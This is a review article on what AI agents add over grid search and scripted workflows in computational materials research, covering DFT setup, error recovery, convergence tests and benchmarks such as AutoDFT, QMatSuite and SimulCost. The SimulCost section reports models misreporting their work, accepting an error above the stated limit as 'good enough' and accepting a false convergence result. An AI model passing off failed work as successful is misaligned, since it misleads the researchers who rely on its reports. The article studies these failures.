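# What AI agents can automate in computational materials research, and what they add over grid search

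## Routine materials calculations, grid search and AI agents

Computational materials science uses computer simulation to predict how a material will behave from its atoms and their arrangement. Researchers use it to screen candidates for batteries, catalysts or magnets before anyone makes a sample, and to explain experimental results. Much of the work is routine, meaning that researchers carefully apply an existing method many times. Ordinary software has been automating parts of this work since about 2011, and since 2023 a growing number of groups have also built AI agents for it. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that plans, runs software, reads the output and decides what to do next.

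### One study from start to finish

A standard case is finding where carbon monoxide binds most strongly on platinum, a pairing that matters in catalytic converters and fuel cells. The flat platinum surface called Pt(111) has four distinct binding sites: on top of an atom, on the bridge between two atoms, and in two kinds of hollow between three atoms, called FCC and HCP.

The researcher first builds a model structure, a slab of platinum a few atoms thick with empty space above it, and makes a copy with the molecule at each site. Next come the numerical settings: how much fine detail the description of the electrons may hold (the plane-wave cutoff), how densely the software samples the repeating crystal (the k-point mesh), how thick to make the slab. Nobody can look the right values up with confidence for a new system, so the researcher runs a convergence test, making a setting finer until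 the result stops changing by more than a chosen tolerance. Only then do the production runs start. They cover the clean slab, the molecule alone, and the slab with the molecule at each site, and a subtraction gives each site its adsorption energy:

E(adsorption) = E(slab with molecule) − E(slab) − E(molecule)

The site with the lowest value ranks first.

Such a ranking depends on small energy differences. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a human expert do this calculation as a benchmark for DREAMS (Michigan), their agent for quantum-mechanical materials calculations, which is unrelated to a later screening system of the same name. The expert's results favored the FCC hollow site over the on-top site by 0.108 electronvolts. A difference that small is meaningful only if every run behind it used compatible settings, and a single study can need hundreds of runs, according to the University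 of Michigan's *DREAMS* page.

### What the calculations compute

Those energies come from density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a material's properties from its atomic structure. Given the elements and positions of the atoms, a DFT program calculates the electron density around them, and from that the total energy, the force on each atom, and properties such as whether the material conducts. One ingredient, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known exact form, so the researcher has to choose an approximation. The expert's 0.108 electronvolts came from a functional called PBE, while an older one, LDA, gave 0.320. Both favour the FCC hollow, but experiments show the molecule on top of a platinum atom, and adjusting the other settings will not resolve that disagreement.

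DFT also requires a lot of computation. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (Yang, 2026), the amount grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies the computation by eight, and the practical limit is somewhere between a hundred and a thousand atoms.

Molecular dynamics (MD) simulates how atoms move over time. The program computes the force on every atom, moves each one a tiny step by Newton's laws, and repeats this perhaps millions of times. From the resulting trajectories, a researcher can determine properties such as how fast ions diffuse or when a crystal melts. DFT can supply the forces, but slowly. A classical force field, a simple formula with fitted constants, can supply them for systems of up to a million atoms, according to Yang's figures, but less accurately.

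Machine-learned potentials fall between the two. They are trained on quantum calculations and predict the forces between atoms with far less computation. Rosen, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Atomistic Simulation Workflows for the AI Era*, credit them with making possible simulations of sizes and durations that quantum methods alone cannot reach. The potentials reproduce errors in the calculations they were trained on, and they can fail on arrangements of atoms unlike any in the training data. But a set of search runs that would be impractical with DFT may take an afternoon with a potential.

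### Grid search and its cost

Once the settings are chosen, most routine studies become a search over possibilities such as surface sites, alloy compositions, temperatures or strains. The search space is the set of parameters, ranges and candidates that the search may try. Grid search, also called a sweep or a scan, tries every combination of values from a fixed list for each parameter.

A grid search runs every combination of parameter values, so the number of runs is the product of the number of values for each parameter. With n values for each of k parameters, that is n^k runs. At twenty values each, one parameter takes 20 runs, two take 400 and three take 8,000. If each run takes an hour, the three-parameter grid would occupy one machine for eleven months. Halving the spacing between values multiplies the number of runs by about 2^k, or about eight for three parameters.

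Grid search can still be practical because no run depends on the result of another. Rosen and colleagues give the example of relaxing the various surfaces cut from one crystal, where software can run all the jobs at once if enough machines are free. A hundred machines would finish the 8,000 one-hour runs in 80 hours. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next trial, usually needs fewer runs, but some must finish before it can choose others.

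A grid is also easy to audit, because the list of runs exists before the first one starts and a colleague can quickly see what it covers and which runs are missing. It also shows how results vary across the range, as well as which one is best. For example, DREAMS (Michigan) finds the lattice constant, the size of a crystal's repeating unit, by calculating the energies of five copies of the crystal, each scaled to a slightly different size, and fitting a curve through them. The lowest point of the curve gives the lattice constant, and how steeply the curve rises from there shows how strongly the crystal resists squeezing. A search for only the lowest point could find the lattice constant but reveal little about that resistance.

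A huge grid is often a sign that its designer left out relevant knowledge. Wang and colleagues calculate that scanning the platinum surface blindly, at a spacing of 0.1 ångström (a hundred-millionth of a millimetre), would produce 121 candidate sites, about thirty times the four that remain after accounting for symmetry. This reduction comes from AutoCat, a conventional software library that identifies the distinct sites, rather than from the language model, and a ten-line script calling AutoCat would achieve the same reduction.

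Another common way to avoid n^k runs is to vary one parameter at a time. Three settings with twenty values each then require 60 runs instead of 8,000. This is safe only where the settings barely affect one another, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoDFT* that many settings interact in VASP, the most widely used DFT program of its type.

### Automation before language models

All of this running and bookkeeping can be automated with a workflow manager, which is ordinary software that runs, tracks and restarts large sets of calculations by fixed rules. *AiiDA* (Pizzi, Cepellotti and colleagues, 2015) describes one that stores each result with the chain of data and calculations that produced it, so that someone else can retrace the work. Another, FireWorks, schedules jobs on supercomputers. Libraries of ready-made procedures are built on top of such schedulers, and a prominent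 one is atomate2, in which Yang counts 28 workflows. One computes how a crystal vibrates by displacing the atoms, sending each displaced structure to a DFT program, gathering the forces and doing the algebra. A more elaborate workflow runs that one three times, with the crystal at its normal volume, slightly expanded and slightly shrunk. According to *Abinit 2025* (2025), the same code works for one material or for 100,000, and keeps records of every job.

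Scripts can also recover from some failures. Custodian, a program that uses no language model, monitors VASP jobs and, according to Rosen and colleagues, corrects dozens of common errors across VASP and one other code.

The largest example of this approach is the Materials Project, a free database that began in 2011. It contains more than 200,000 materials and 577,000 molecules, according to Berkeley Lab (2026), which runs it. Screening was also in use well before AI agents. By 2020, researchers had screened over 5,000 candidate compounds in the database for a magnetic material that might serve for cooling, found a compound of manganese and antimony, and made it in the laboratory.

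A fair test compares an agent with both manual work and a script. Outperforming a scientist who prepares input files by hand is not very hard. The script, once an expert has written it, treats every material identically and takes almost no extra effort per run.

Horton, Huck and colleagues (2025) write in *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project* that their data production faces a "human rate limit" because automated workflows still need considerable intervention. In *AutoDFT*, Yang, Wang and colleagues explain that this is because an expert has to specify the inputs, convergence criteria and rules for handling failures in advance for each type of calculation, and the software cannot reason about cases the expert did not foresee.

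### How an agent works

Agents are meant to fill that gap. They work in a repeated cycle of thinking, acting and observing. The language model reasons about the task, takes an action such as writing an input file or submitting a job, reads the result, and reasons again. *Computational materials agents* (2026), a review of the field, divides an agent into a model, a harness and skills. The model does the reasoning and writing. The harness is the surrounding code that tracks the task, passes requests to the right tool and enforces the stopping rules. Skills are the tools, which build structures, launch simulations or extract numbers from output files. In a materials calculation, the agent turns a request into a defined task, runs it, checks the output and error messages, and then revises the task, accepts the result or stops.

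The first of those steps involves more choices than it seems to. A request for a band gap (an energy gap that insulators and semiconductors have and metals lack) may leave open where the structure comes from, which approximation to use, how tightly to converge, how much computing time to use and what error is tolerable. Whoever writes a script makes these choices once for every material, whereas an agent can make them case by case. The agent may also choose differently when a study is repeated. Wang and colleagues report that repeated runs of their platinum study followed a similar overall pattern but varied in the number of steps, the intermediate decisions and the repairs.

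Some systems called agents use the language model only at the start, to write a plan that fixed rules then execute. Yang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a nickel slab, where a plan written in advance may leave out the slab's magnetism. The error then carries into the next step, and the workflow can fail before it reaches the target quantity. Their system, AutoDFT, writes the settings for each step only once it has the results of the previous ones, and can add or drop steps as it runs.

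### What an agent can decide

An agent can take part in a search in three ways, and much of the confusion about what agents add comes from failing to distinguish them.

An AI agent can run a grid that someone else defined. If told to compute four sites with two functionals, it sets up the eight cases, runs them and ranks the results. A workflow manager would compute the same eight cases, so the agent can only add quicker setup or better repair of failed runs.

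An AI agent can choose points within a fixed search space, using early results to decide which combination to try next and when to stop. The natural way to compare it with full grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation is to count the runs each needs to reach the same answer.

An agent can also change the search space, for instance by proposing that the platinum surface should have a step, or that the functional is at fault and a different class of method should be added to the search. A grid search can't find a candidate that nobody put on the grid, so the agent's proposals should be compared with a scientist's judgement rather than with the n^k calculations of a full grid.

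*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research agents, finds that current systems in chemistry and materials are strongest where the objective is explicit and the search space is bounded. Running a grid and choosing points meet those conditions, but most of the third activity does not. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) had already noted that researchers "frequently gloss over" how much manual work goes into setting the objective, defining the search space and narrowing it to the relevant part.

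Wang and colleagues offer a way to keep those people in view. They split a computational study into five stages and define six levels of automation, from L0 to L5, according to how much of each stage has passed from human to machine. Applied to their platinum study, the stages come out roughly like this:

| Stage | What it settles | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific question | What to find out | People |
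| Design space (the search space) | Which candidates and variables to consider | People, who listed sites, orientations and functionals in advance |
| Search algorithm | How to work through the candidates | The agent, using tools that people built |
| Execution | Setting up, running and processing | The agent |
| Exception handling | What to do when something fails | The agent, under checks that people wrote |

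Workflow managers rank at about L1 on this scale because they follow prewritten control logic. Agents that can judge intermediate results and respond to failures reach L2. L3 means searching a given space autonomously, and building or restructuring that space requires L4 or higher. Wang and colleagues rate DREAMS (Michigan) at "L2+", approaching L3, and accept that full L3 would need tests on problems without known solutions. The rating seems fair, though perhaps a little generous on the search itself. Their procedure for the platinum problem is a grid search managed by an agent, which builds the listed configurations, computes an energy for each and takes the lowest.

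The levels classify systems by who makes each decision and don't measure how good the decisions are. An agent that picks every point itself could reach L3 and still need more runs than a grid search. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) includes a more direct test among its criteria for autonomy: how much a system's way of moving through the search space improves on brute force.

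## Setting up, running and repairing a standard calculation

A search can compare calculations only if each one runs and gives a reliable result. Agent developers have put much of their effort into ensuring this, and one considers the problem largely solved. However, an agent's success rate still needs to be compared with that of a fixed script.

### From a sentence to a number

*Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents at Argonne National Laboratory that carried out a whole calculation. The request was for the phonon dispersion of gold, the frequencies at which the crystal can vibrate. One agent built the crystal structure. Another looked for a potential file, which holds the fitted constants of a classical force field, and found one in an online repository after its first downloads failed. A third wrote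 the input script for LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program.

LAMMPS rejected the script because of invalid commands. The agents corrected it step by step until the crystal relaxed, meaning its atoms settled into their lowest-energy positions. They then displaced the atoms and ran the resulting 192 folders as a batch on the laboratory's cluster. Their plot of the frequencies matched a human expert's.

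The 192 folders are far more than the calculation needs. A block of gold two unit cells wide in each direction contains 32 atoms, and moving each of them forwards and backwards along three axes gives exactly 192 runs. But all the atoms in a gold crystal are equivalent, and software that recognises this needs only one displaced copy. The agents probably lost the symmetry information at some step. The extra runs take little time with a classical force field, but with DFT the same mistake would multiply the computing time nearly two hundredfold without producing an error message.

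A DFT request follows the same steps with different files. VASP needs one file for the structure, one for the pseudopotentials (which stand in for the inner electrons), one for the k-point mesh, and one named INCAR for most other settings. INCAR is easy to get wrong because its entries depend on one another. *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Reliable VASP INCAR Generation* (2026) gives the example of a model that was asked to relax a table salt crystal but wrote settings that held the atoms still. VASP accepts such a file, finishes normally and returns the starting structure. This is a silent error, meaning that the calculation finishes without an error message but gives a wrong or meaningless result. A short set of rules called VASPGuard catches this error by checking whether the settings match the type of calculation requested.

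Many properties also need a chain of runs. For a band structure, the researcher relaxes the crystal, calculates its electron density, and then starts another run that reads the saved density. If that last run reads the wrong file, it may still finish. Extracting the property at the end is simpler because the output has a fixed format, so ordinary code can do it.

### Prepared tools, free code and teams

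Some agents work only through prepared tools and never write an input file. *From Experiments to Expertise* (Huang, 2026) presents QMatSuite, a platform that translates an agent's commands, such as "set parameters" or "run calculation", into the file formats of 15 simulation programs. The agent can still choose a bad value, but it is less likely to invent a keyword or misplace a file.

*An Agentic Framework for Autonomous Materials Computation* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) restricts the model further. Its VASP agent selects from a library of procedures based on established practice, and the language model fills in the INCAR settings at each step. The user supplies the other input files. On 80 tasks, this design raised the completion rate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 66% to 98%. The accuracy score rose only from 46% to 73%, so many runs that finished were still wrong. Relaxations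 scored above 95% on average across the models tested. Transition states, the highest-energy points along a reaction path, stayed inaccurate even when every step finished, partly because they need manual inspection at several stages.

An agent that relies on a library of prepared tools can do only what those tools allow, while agents that write their own code don't have this limit. According to *Computational materials agents*, MatClaw writes Python that calls materials libraries and remote supercomputers directly, and it looks up the libraries' source code when something breaks. It can in principle attempt anything the libraries support, including combinations nobody prepared, but it can also make mistakes that a prepared tool would prevent.

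Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) test this kind of freedom in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* Their benchmark, AutoMat, gives coding agents a claim from a real paper and asks them to reconstruct the procedure, which the paper may describe incompletely. *Computational materials agents* describes one task in which the agent reached an accuracy of 0.8894, against the paper's reported value of about 0.89, but used the wrong temperature variable and a different subset of the data.

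Multi-agent teams, such as Argonne's, divide the work by role. Each agent needs only short instructions and a few tools, and a person can see where one hands over to the next. According to the review, this division also requires more coordination and creates more places for an error to pass from one role to another. Neither the Argonne group nor the team behind AutoDFT, a seven-agent system, reports testing a single agent with all the same tools, so it's hard to say how much the division into roles contributes.

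### What fixed error handlers already recover

Error handlers in ordinary software work from a list of known errors. *aflow++* (2022) describes a typical one, which scans VASP's output for these errors, chooses a treatment based on the current error and any earlier ones, applies it, and logs each correction. Users can tell it to ignore certain errors or avoid certain treatments.

Huber, Minotakis and colleagues (2025) provide the best measure of how often this works. For *MC3D*, a database of computed crystal structures, they used the workflow manager AiiDA to run relaxations of 38,739 structures with Quantum ESPRESSO, an open-source DFT program. The first run succeeded for 67.4% of the workflows. The error handlers fixed more than half of the rest, bringing the total to 85.5%.

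These handlers may change only numerical details that help a run converge, such as how strongly each cycle mixes in the new electron density, and not settings that would alter the physical result. An agent has no such restriction unless somebody builds one in. AutoDFT's recovery agent, for instance, can replace the whole INCAR file, and the check that follows ensures only that the new inputs are well formed. The freedom to change any setting gives the agent more ways to fix a failed run, but a run completed with different settings may no longer be comparable with the others in a ranking.

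A fixed workflow also leaves out cases that its rules don't cover. Huber and colleagues discarded 244,962 entries before any calculation because the crystals were disordered, meaning that the measured structure gives only an average occupancy for some atomic sites. Someone has to turn that average into a definite arrangement of atoms, which often takes chemical judgement.

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) built DeMARS for this task in *Agentic programs*. Ordinary code generates candidate structures, relaxes them with a machine-learned potential and checks the results, while a language model makes only the decisions that the code's rules don't cover. In one crystal of rubidium, chromium, oxygen and fluorine, random placement gave 18 of 48 chromium units the wrong number of fluorine atoms. The language model inferred from the charges and from related compounds that each unit should hold exactly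 one. Building the crystal that way lowered its energy by 0.034 electronvolts per atom. An error handler would not have suggested this change, because no calculation had failed.

### QMatSuite's 135 materials and 98 molecules

Huang tested QMatSuite in March 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and Quantum ESPRESSO as the simulation code. The agent had to relax the structures of 135 materials and calculate their band structures from short requests that gave no numerical settings. It completed 115 (85.2%) without help, and the other 20 timed out. The completion rate was 100% for simple metals but 62 to 65% for layered transition-metal compounds and topological insulators (materials that insulate inside but conduct at the surface).

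That total is almost the same as the 85.5% that Huber and colleagues reached with fixed handlers and the same DFT program. The two sets of materials differ, so the match is partly luck. QMatSuite's agent also had to produce band structures, while the MC3D workflows only relaxed structures, excluded the difficult lanthanides and actinides, and used settings experts had tuned in advance. Still, the comparison suggests that the agent's main contribution was to replace the advance preparation. A scientist with 135 unfamiliar materials and no workflow would save a lot of time, but a group that already runs AiiDA on relaxations would have less reason to switch.

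The test on molecules used a different model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and a different program, ORCA. The agent completed 91 of 98 geometry optimisations. For molecules with reference data, bond lengths differed from measured values by 0.52% on average and bond angles by about half a degree. In two of the seven failures, the calculation had converged but the agent reported that it had failed. A fixed rule that looks for ORCA's convergence message would probably have classified those two correctly.

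### The agent's errors and the method's errors

QMatSuite's lattice constants differed from experiment by 1.02% on average, which is normal for PBE, the functional used. Its band gaps were off by an average of 1.76 electronvolts, which is more than silicon's entire gap of about 1.1. PBE is known to underestimate band gaps, and Huang attributes most of the error to it, as well as the incorrect prediction that five of the materials are metals. Huang describes all five as strongly correlated insulators, a class that PBE handles badly. That description is doubtful for α-tin, which physicists usually class as having no gap, but blaming the functional is reasonable for the group.

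Isolating the agent's errors requires a reference calculation that uses the same functional. A comparison with experiment combines the agent's errors with the functional's, so the average error would hide a poor choice of k-point mesh by the agent.

Yang and colleagues tested AutoDFT on 20 materials from the Materials Project, comparing its results with the database's values, which were also calculated with PBE. Depending on the language model, the average error was 0.26 to 0.80 electronvolts for band gaps and 0.29 to 0.41 electronvolts per atom for formation energies, which measure how stable a compound is relative to its elements. Yang and colleagues consider this reasonable agreement. I would not say so for formation energies, and neither would most people who screen materials, since competing compounds often differ by a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom.

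 Part of the discrepancy may come from corrections that the Materials Project adds to its raw energies.

For the sixteen materials that gave valid results with all three language models, the average band-gap error was 0.80 electronvolts with GPT-5.2, 0.46 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.30 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The materials, the DFT program and the reference values were the same each time, so the spread must come mostly from differences in how the models set up and ran the calculations, not from PBE's weaknesses.

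The Argonne comparison with a human expert isolates execution even more strictly. The expert reused the structures and potential files that the agents had produced and ran the same kinds of simulation on six metals, alloys and semiconductors. For five of them, the lattice constants and cohesive energies (the energy that holds the crystal together) agreed to the last printed digit. For a gold–copper alloy, the cohesive energies differed by 0.018%. This is good evidence that the agents can operate LAMMPS. The comparison does not test whether they chose a suitable potential. Vriza and colleagues identify that choice as the largest influence on the results and leave it to human oversight.

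An agent's result can match an expert's and still be wrong. For titanium, both the agents and the expert list the first two edges of the hexagonal cell as 2.96357 and 2.5665 ångström, although those edges are equal in any hexagonal crystal. The smaller number is 2.96357 multiplied by the sine of 120 degrees, so it appears to be the width of the simulation box. The agents and the expert seem to have copied the same wrong line of output.

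The Argonne system does go beyond an error handler in its melting simulations. These need a crystal that is half solid and half liquid before the heating begins, and a vision model checks an image of the atoms for this. If the check fails, the agents adjust the simulation and run it again. A programmer could write a numerical test for this, but would have to think of it beforehand.

### How AutoDFT recovers from failures

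AutoDFT's language model plans the steps, writes the settings for each one as it comes up, and helps monitor and repair the runs. While VASP runs, a rule-based monitor checks the log every ten minutes for oscillating energies, stalled forces and known error messages. The language model reads the log only when the rules raise an alarm or after every fifth check. A typical relaxation involves about 50 rule-based checks and one to four calls to the model.

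If the monitor stops a run, a recovery agent receives the settings, the logs and the record of earlier attempts, and proposes new inputs, up to three times per step. When a run converges, a reflector agent judges whether the result is physically plausible. It can accept the result, repeat the step with stricter settings, or change the remaining plan. Ordinary error handlers don't assess converged results because they respond only to failures.

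Yang and colleagues measured all this on 34 tasks from VASP's documentation. With GPT-5.2, AutoDFT solved 94.1% of them, against 67.6% for handwritten templates with no language model. They also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare four versions of the system, with three runs of each:

| Version | What the language model does | Tasks solved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Plans the steps; templates supply the settings | 75.5% |
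| Static plan | Plans the steps and writes every setting in advance | 76.5% |
| Static plan with repair | The same, and also repairs failed runs | 81.4% |
| Full AutoDFT | Writes settings step by step, monitors, repairs and reviews results | 91.2% |

Repair after a failure added about five percentage points, which is close to the variation between runs. The full AutoDFT system brought a larger gain. In a separate test, removing the reflector reduced the number of solved tasks from 31 to 28. Only two of the 31 benchmark tasks solved with Gemini had involved a repair, a stopped run or a change of plan, so much of the benefit probably came from avoiding errors by writing each step's settings after seeing the previous results.

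The handwritten templates may also have been a weak baseline. They solved only half of the relaxation tasks, while the MC3D workflows completed 85.5% of a far larger set. MC3D used different materials and a different program, but a comparison with a mature workflow manager would have been more convincing. The gains over the templates were largest in relaxations, vibrations and molecular dynamics. The templates were already reliable for several simpler calculations.

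### Checking the files before the run

When a run fails, the computing time it has used is wasted, so *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks for errors beforehand. Its agent first writes a "workflow contract" that lists the stages, the files each stage must produce or read, and the conditions for starting each stage. The agent then generates the input files. Ordinary code compares those files with the contract and with the DFT program's rules, and sends any error back for correction before the run can start.

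Three small, inexpensive models each passed all 44 test cases with this system. Vegh and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4-mini on 23 of the cases, adding the system's parts one at a time. The model alone passed none. With the program's documentation it passed 1.4%, and with the contract it passed 58.0%. Code that rejected faulty projects raised this to 79.7%, and letting the agent correct them raised it to 100%. A version that made repairs only after a failed run passed 71.0%. Its repair step ran 14 times and fixed five cases.

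RESCU, the DFT program in these tests, is fairly obscure, so a further test used VASP, which presumably appeared far more often in the model's training data. Without the surrounding system, the model wrote inputs that ran in 7 of 19 cases. It never carried the saved electron density over from one stage to the next, which 13 of the cases required. The full system passed all 19 cases.

These results are impressive, but the decisive parts of the system are ordinary software. People assembled the validation rules from documentation, tutorials and tested conventions, and adapted the test cases from similar material. The agent's contribution beyond a workflow manager is turning a written request into a new chain of calculations. Vegh and colleagues tested this on a rhodium catalyst study that matched no tutorial, and the agent regenerated all 23 setup files. Experts had designed the study, and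 the test did not include rerunning the calculations.

### Is execution "largely solved"?

Huang writes that running quantum simulations correctly is a "largely solved" problem. *Computational materials agents*, published six months later, finds that most successes come from "scaffolded" settings, where the developers have chosen the software, the type of task, the expected output and the checks in advance. A change as small as a missing pseudopotential, or a keyword that a new version of a package interprets differently, can break such a system.

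Huang's claim is fair for relaxing an ordinary crystal with prepared tools. It is less consistent with the completion rate of 62 to 65% for the harder groups of materials, or with Huang's own first run of a six-step calculation of a magnetic property of iron, which gave a result 47% away from the literature value.

Deciding between the two views would require testing the same model on the same unfamiliar tasks while removing the scaffolding piece by piece. Scoring would have to count silent errors as failures and compare each value with a reference from the same method. A mature workflow manager should also run the same tasks for comparison, wherever it can. Vegh and colleagues did part of this with a small model. *DFT-Agent Bench* (2026) studies scaffold effects, and *CompMat-Bench* (2026) is a broader benchmark of agents in computational materials science.

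The latest results come from multireference quantum chemistry, a neighbouring and harder field that deals with molecules that a single arrangement of electrons can't describe. In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?* (2026), an agent received all the information it needed to reproduce published results. Of the 2,459 jobs it submitted, 1,253 reproduced their targets. The agent had to correct about a third of the calculations at least once, and the most common reason for failure was reaching the limit of eight attempts.

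*Autonomous Multireference Quantum Chemistry with Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) comes closer to the test needed to settle the dispute. It compares a specialised team of agents with Claude Opus 5.5, a late-2026 model, given a short prompt and access to a supercomputer. In tests on two reactions, Claude's calculations converged and its choices of orbitals appeared consistent. But in one reaction, Claude missed a crossing between two electronic states and left out the type of calculation that the crossing requires. The specialised team caught it. Two reactions are a very small sample, but this failure differs from the invalid commands and missing files that stopped earlier agents, and neither an error handler nor a check of the input files would have found it.

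## Choosing numerical settings: an agent's guess against a sweep

A calculation can run cleanly, pass every file check and still give an inaccurate result because its numerical settings were too coarse. Experts normally find adequate settings with a convergence test, which is a small grid search over one setting at a time. A language model can instead suggest a value immediately, based on its training data. In the tests published so far, this approach has been unreliable and has usually required more computation than the sweep it was meant to replace.

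### What a convergence test establishes

A simulation approximates something continuous with a finite set of numbers. A fluid simulator divides space into cells and time into steps. In DFT, the plane-wave cutoff limits how many waves describe the electrons, and the k-point mesh sets how many points sample reciprocal space. Refining any of these settings brings the result closer to the exact answer of the chosen method, but the run takes longer. Doubling the k-point mesh in all three directions gives up to eight times as many points, and doubling the cutoff energy gives about 2.8 times as many waves.

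*Prediction of Novel Li-AgII-F Compounds using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) contains an ordinary convergence test. The total energy hardly changed above a cutoff of about 500 electronvolts, so the researchers used 600 for all later calculations.

The largest acceptable change depends on the purpose. *TritonDFT* (Hu, Talit and colleagues, 2026) gives three common tolerances: 20 millielectronvolts (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom for coarse screening, 10 for standard high-throughput work, and 1 for delicate questions such as which of two crystal phases is more stable.

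A convergence test compares each run with finer runs because it has no exact answer to use. If the whole range is too coarse, the finest run is a bad reference and the test can be misleading. A researcher also has to keep the same value throughout a comparison, even after finding a better one. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents in theoretical physics, applies this rule in one of its DFT tasks. The agent has to run the graded calculation at a prescribed cutoff and do its convergence checks separately, and it may not substitute a value it considers better.

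Copying settings from earlier papers can be impractical because the papers may not report all of them. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (Sharma, 2026) used a small language model to audit 57 studies of two-dimensional materials. The model found every setting needed to repeat the calculation in only 19 of them. It missed about a third of the settings that the papers did report, so the number of complete papers is probably higher.

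### Why a "safe" guess can cost more than a sweep

If the compute time for a run rises as the cube of the resolution, and a run at resolution 10 takes one unit, then a sweep over 10, 20, 40 and 80 takes 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 units. Someone who skips the sweep and picks 160 to be safe uses 4,096 units, about seven times as much. They also can't tell whether the result has converged, because they have no other run to compare it with.

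The last run uses almost 90% of the sweep's compute, so a good guess can save little. If 40 is fine enough, a scientist who knew this in advance would still need the run at 80 to demonstrate it. Those two runs use 576 units of compute, only nine fewer than the full sweep.

Guessing a setting of 40 takes less compute than a sweep only if nobody asks for evidence that 40 is adequate, in which case it takes 64 units. The choice of setting affects compute use more in production, where runs on 100 similar materials would take 6,400 units in total at 40 and 409,600 at 160. The sweep therefore saves many times the compute it uses, provided that the setting found on one material suits the others.

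### SimulCost's test of guesses and trials

Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SimulCost*, measured how well language models make this choice. Their main results, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, cover 11 simulators of fluids, heat, solids and plasmas. They measure computation by counting each simulator's main operations, so the count doesn't depend on the computer. They report a twelfth simulator, a plasma code called EPOCH, separately because they could measure its computation only by running time. One of the 11, a simulator of heat flow along a line, follows the cubic rule above because finer cells also require shorter time steps.

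In 2,643 tasks the model gets a single guess. In another 2,304 it gets up to ten trials, and after each one it sees the difference from a finer run, whether that difference meets the tolerance, and the cost so far. The benchmark doesn't charge the model for the finer run. The score for each task is its efficiency:

E = (C_reference / C_model) × S

S is 1 if the result is accurate enough and 0 otherwise. For a single guess, C_reference is the compute used by the least demanding adequate setting that a scan found. For repeated trials, it is the compute used by the whole scan. For most settings, the scan starts coarse and refines by a fixed ratio until neighbouring runs agree. An efficiency of 1 with repeated trials means that the model saved no compute compared with a simple loop.

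| Model | Success, one guess | Success, up to ten trials | Cost of trials against a scan, successes only | The same, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 80.8% | 1.5 times | 1.18 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 77.1% | 1.5 times | 0.91 times |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% | 70.6% | 2.3 times | 2.89 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 67.7% | 1.7 times | 0.98 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 66.1% | 2.7 times | 2.08 times |

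The models' first guesses succeeded in 45 to 62% of tasks, but in only 34 to 50% at the strictest accuracy level. Successful guesses typically used two to six times as much compute as the least demanding adequate setting. Allowing up to ten trials raised the success rate to 66 to 81%, but the successful searches used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much compute as scanning. With failures included, two models used slightly less compute than the scan, but this is hardly a saving because they left between a quarter and a third of the tasks unsolved.

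Cao and colleagues kept only tasks that the scan could solve, so the benchmark favours the scan on success rate. The comparison of compute use is fairer. Bisection, a cleverer classical method that repeatedly halves the range, didn't beat the scan either and used 8% more compute. The order of the earlier runs makes little difference when the last run uses most of the compute.

Models did worst on settings specific to one simulator. Their first guesses succeeded in 33% of those tasks, compared with 56 to 59% for grid resolution, time step and stopping tolerance. But their successful guesses for resolution were the most wasteful, using 3.6 times the minimum computation needed for an adequate result. The models seem to have learned which resolutions work, but not how much computation they require. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made no consistent difference.

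### How the models went wrong

The experts on the team read the logs and found five recurring patterns. The one that used the most computation was continuing after success. In a fluid simulation, one model met the tolerance on its first trial, at resolution 20, and then doubled the resolution five times. The last run failed, and the total computation came to about 15,000 times that of the first trial. (The paper's summary gives 1,500, which appears to be an error.) Because the task accepted a difference as large as 0.6 between neighbouring runs, a careful engineer might also have refined once or twice more.

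Another model searched without a strategy. Its grid spacing of 0.025 gave an error of 0.000307, just above the limit of 0.0003. It then tried 0.024, 0.023, 0.0245 and 0.0248, which nearly quadrupled its total computation without meeting the limit, and accepted the error of 0.000307 as good enough. The scan had selected a spacing of 0.01.

False positives are more worrying for anyone automating convergence tests. In one case, a model set a stopping tolerance so loose that the heat simulator quit after one iteration. The finer check run also quit after one iteration, so the two results were identical and the test reported perfect convergence. The model accepted the result. A script that checked only the difference between the runs would have accepted it too, but adding a rule that requires a minimum number of iterations would catch the error.

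The remaining two patterns are reusing a habitual value and choosing an overly cautious one. For one setting in the fluid simulators, Llama chose 1.5 in all 134 of its cases and Claude in 117, although the best value was usually 1.0. In EPOCH, a model set 1,000 simulated particles per cell "to be safe". This was a hundred times the reference value and used about 200 times as much computation as necessary.

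### Worked examples and Bayesian optimisation

Old simulation logs help a model choose settings for a quick preview but may do harm in a search. Cao and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet examples of earlier runs on five simulators. The examples raised the success rate of single guesses from 47% to between 64 and 75%, but lowered the success rate with repeated trials from 64% to between 46 and 53%. They appear to have anchored the model, which stayed close to the values it had seen instead of exploring. When the examples included the amount of computation each run used, the model's first guesses also needed less computation than when they left it out.

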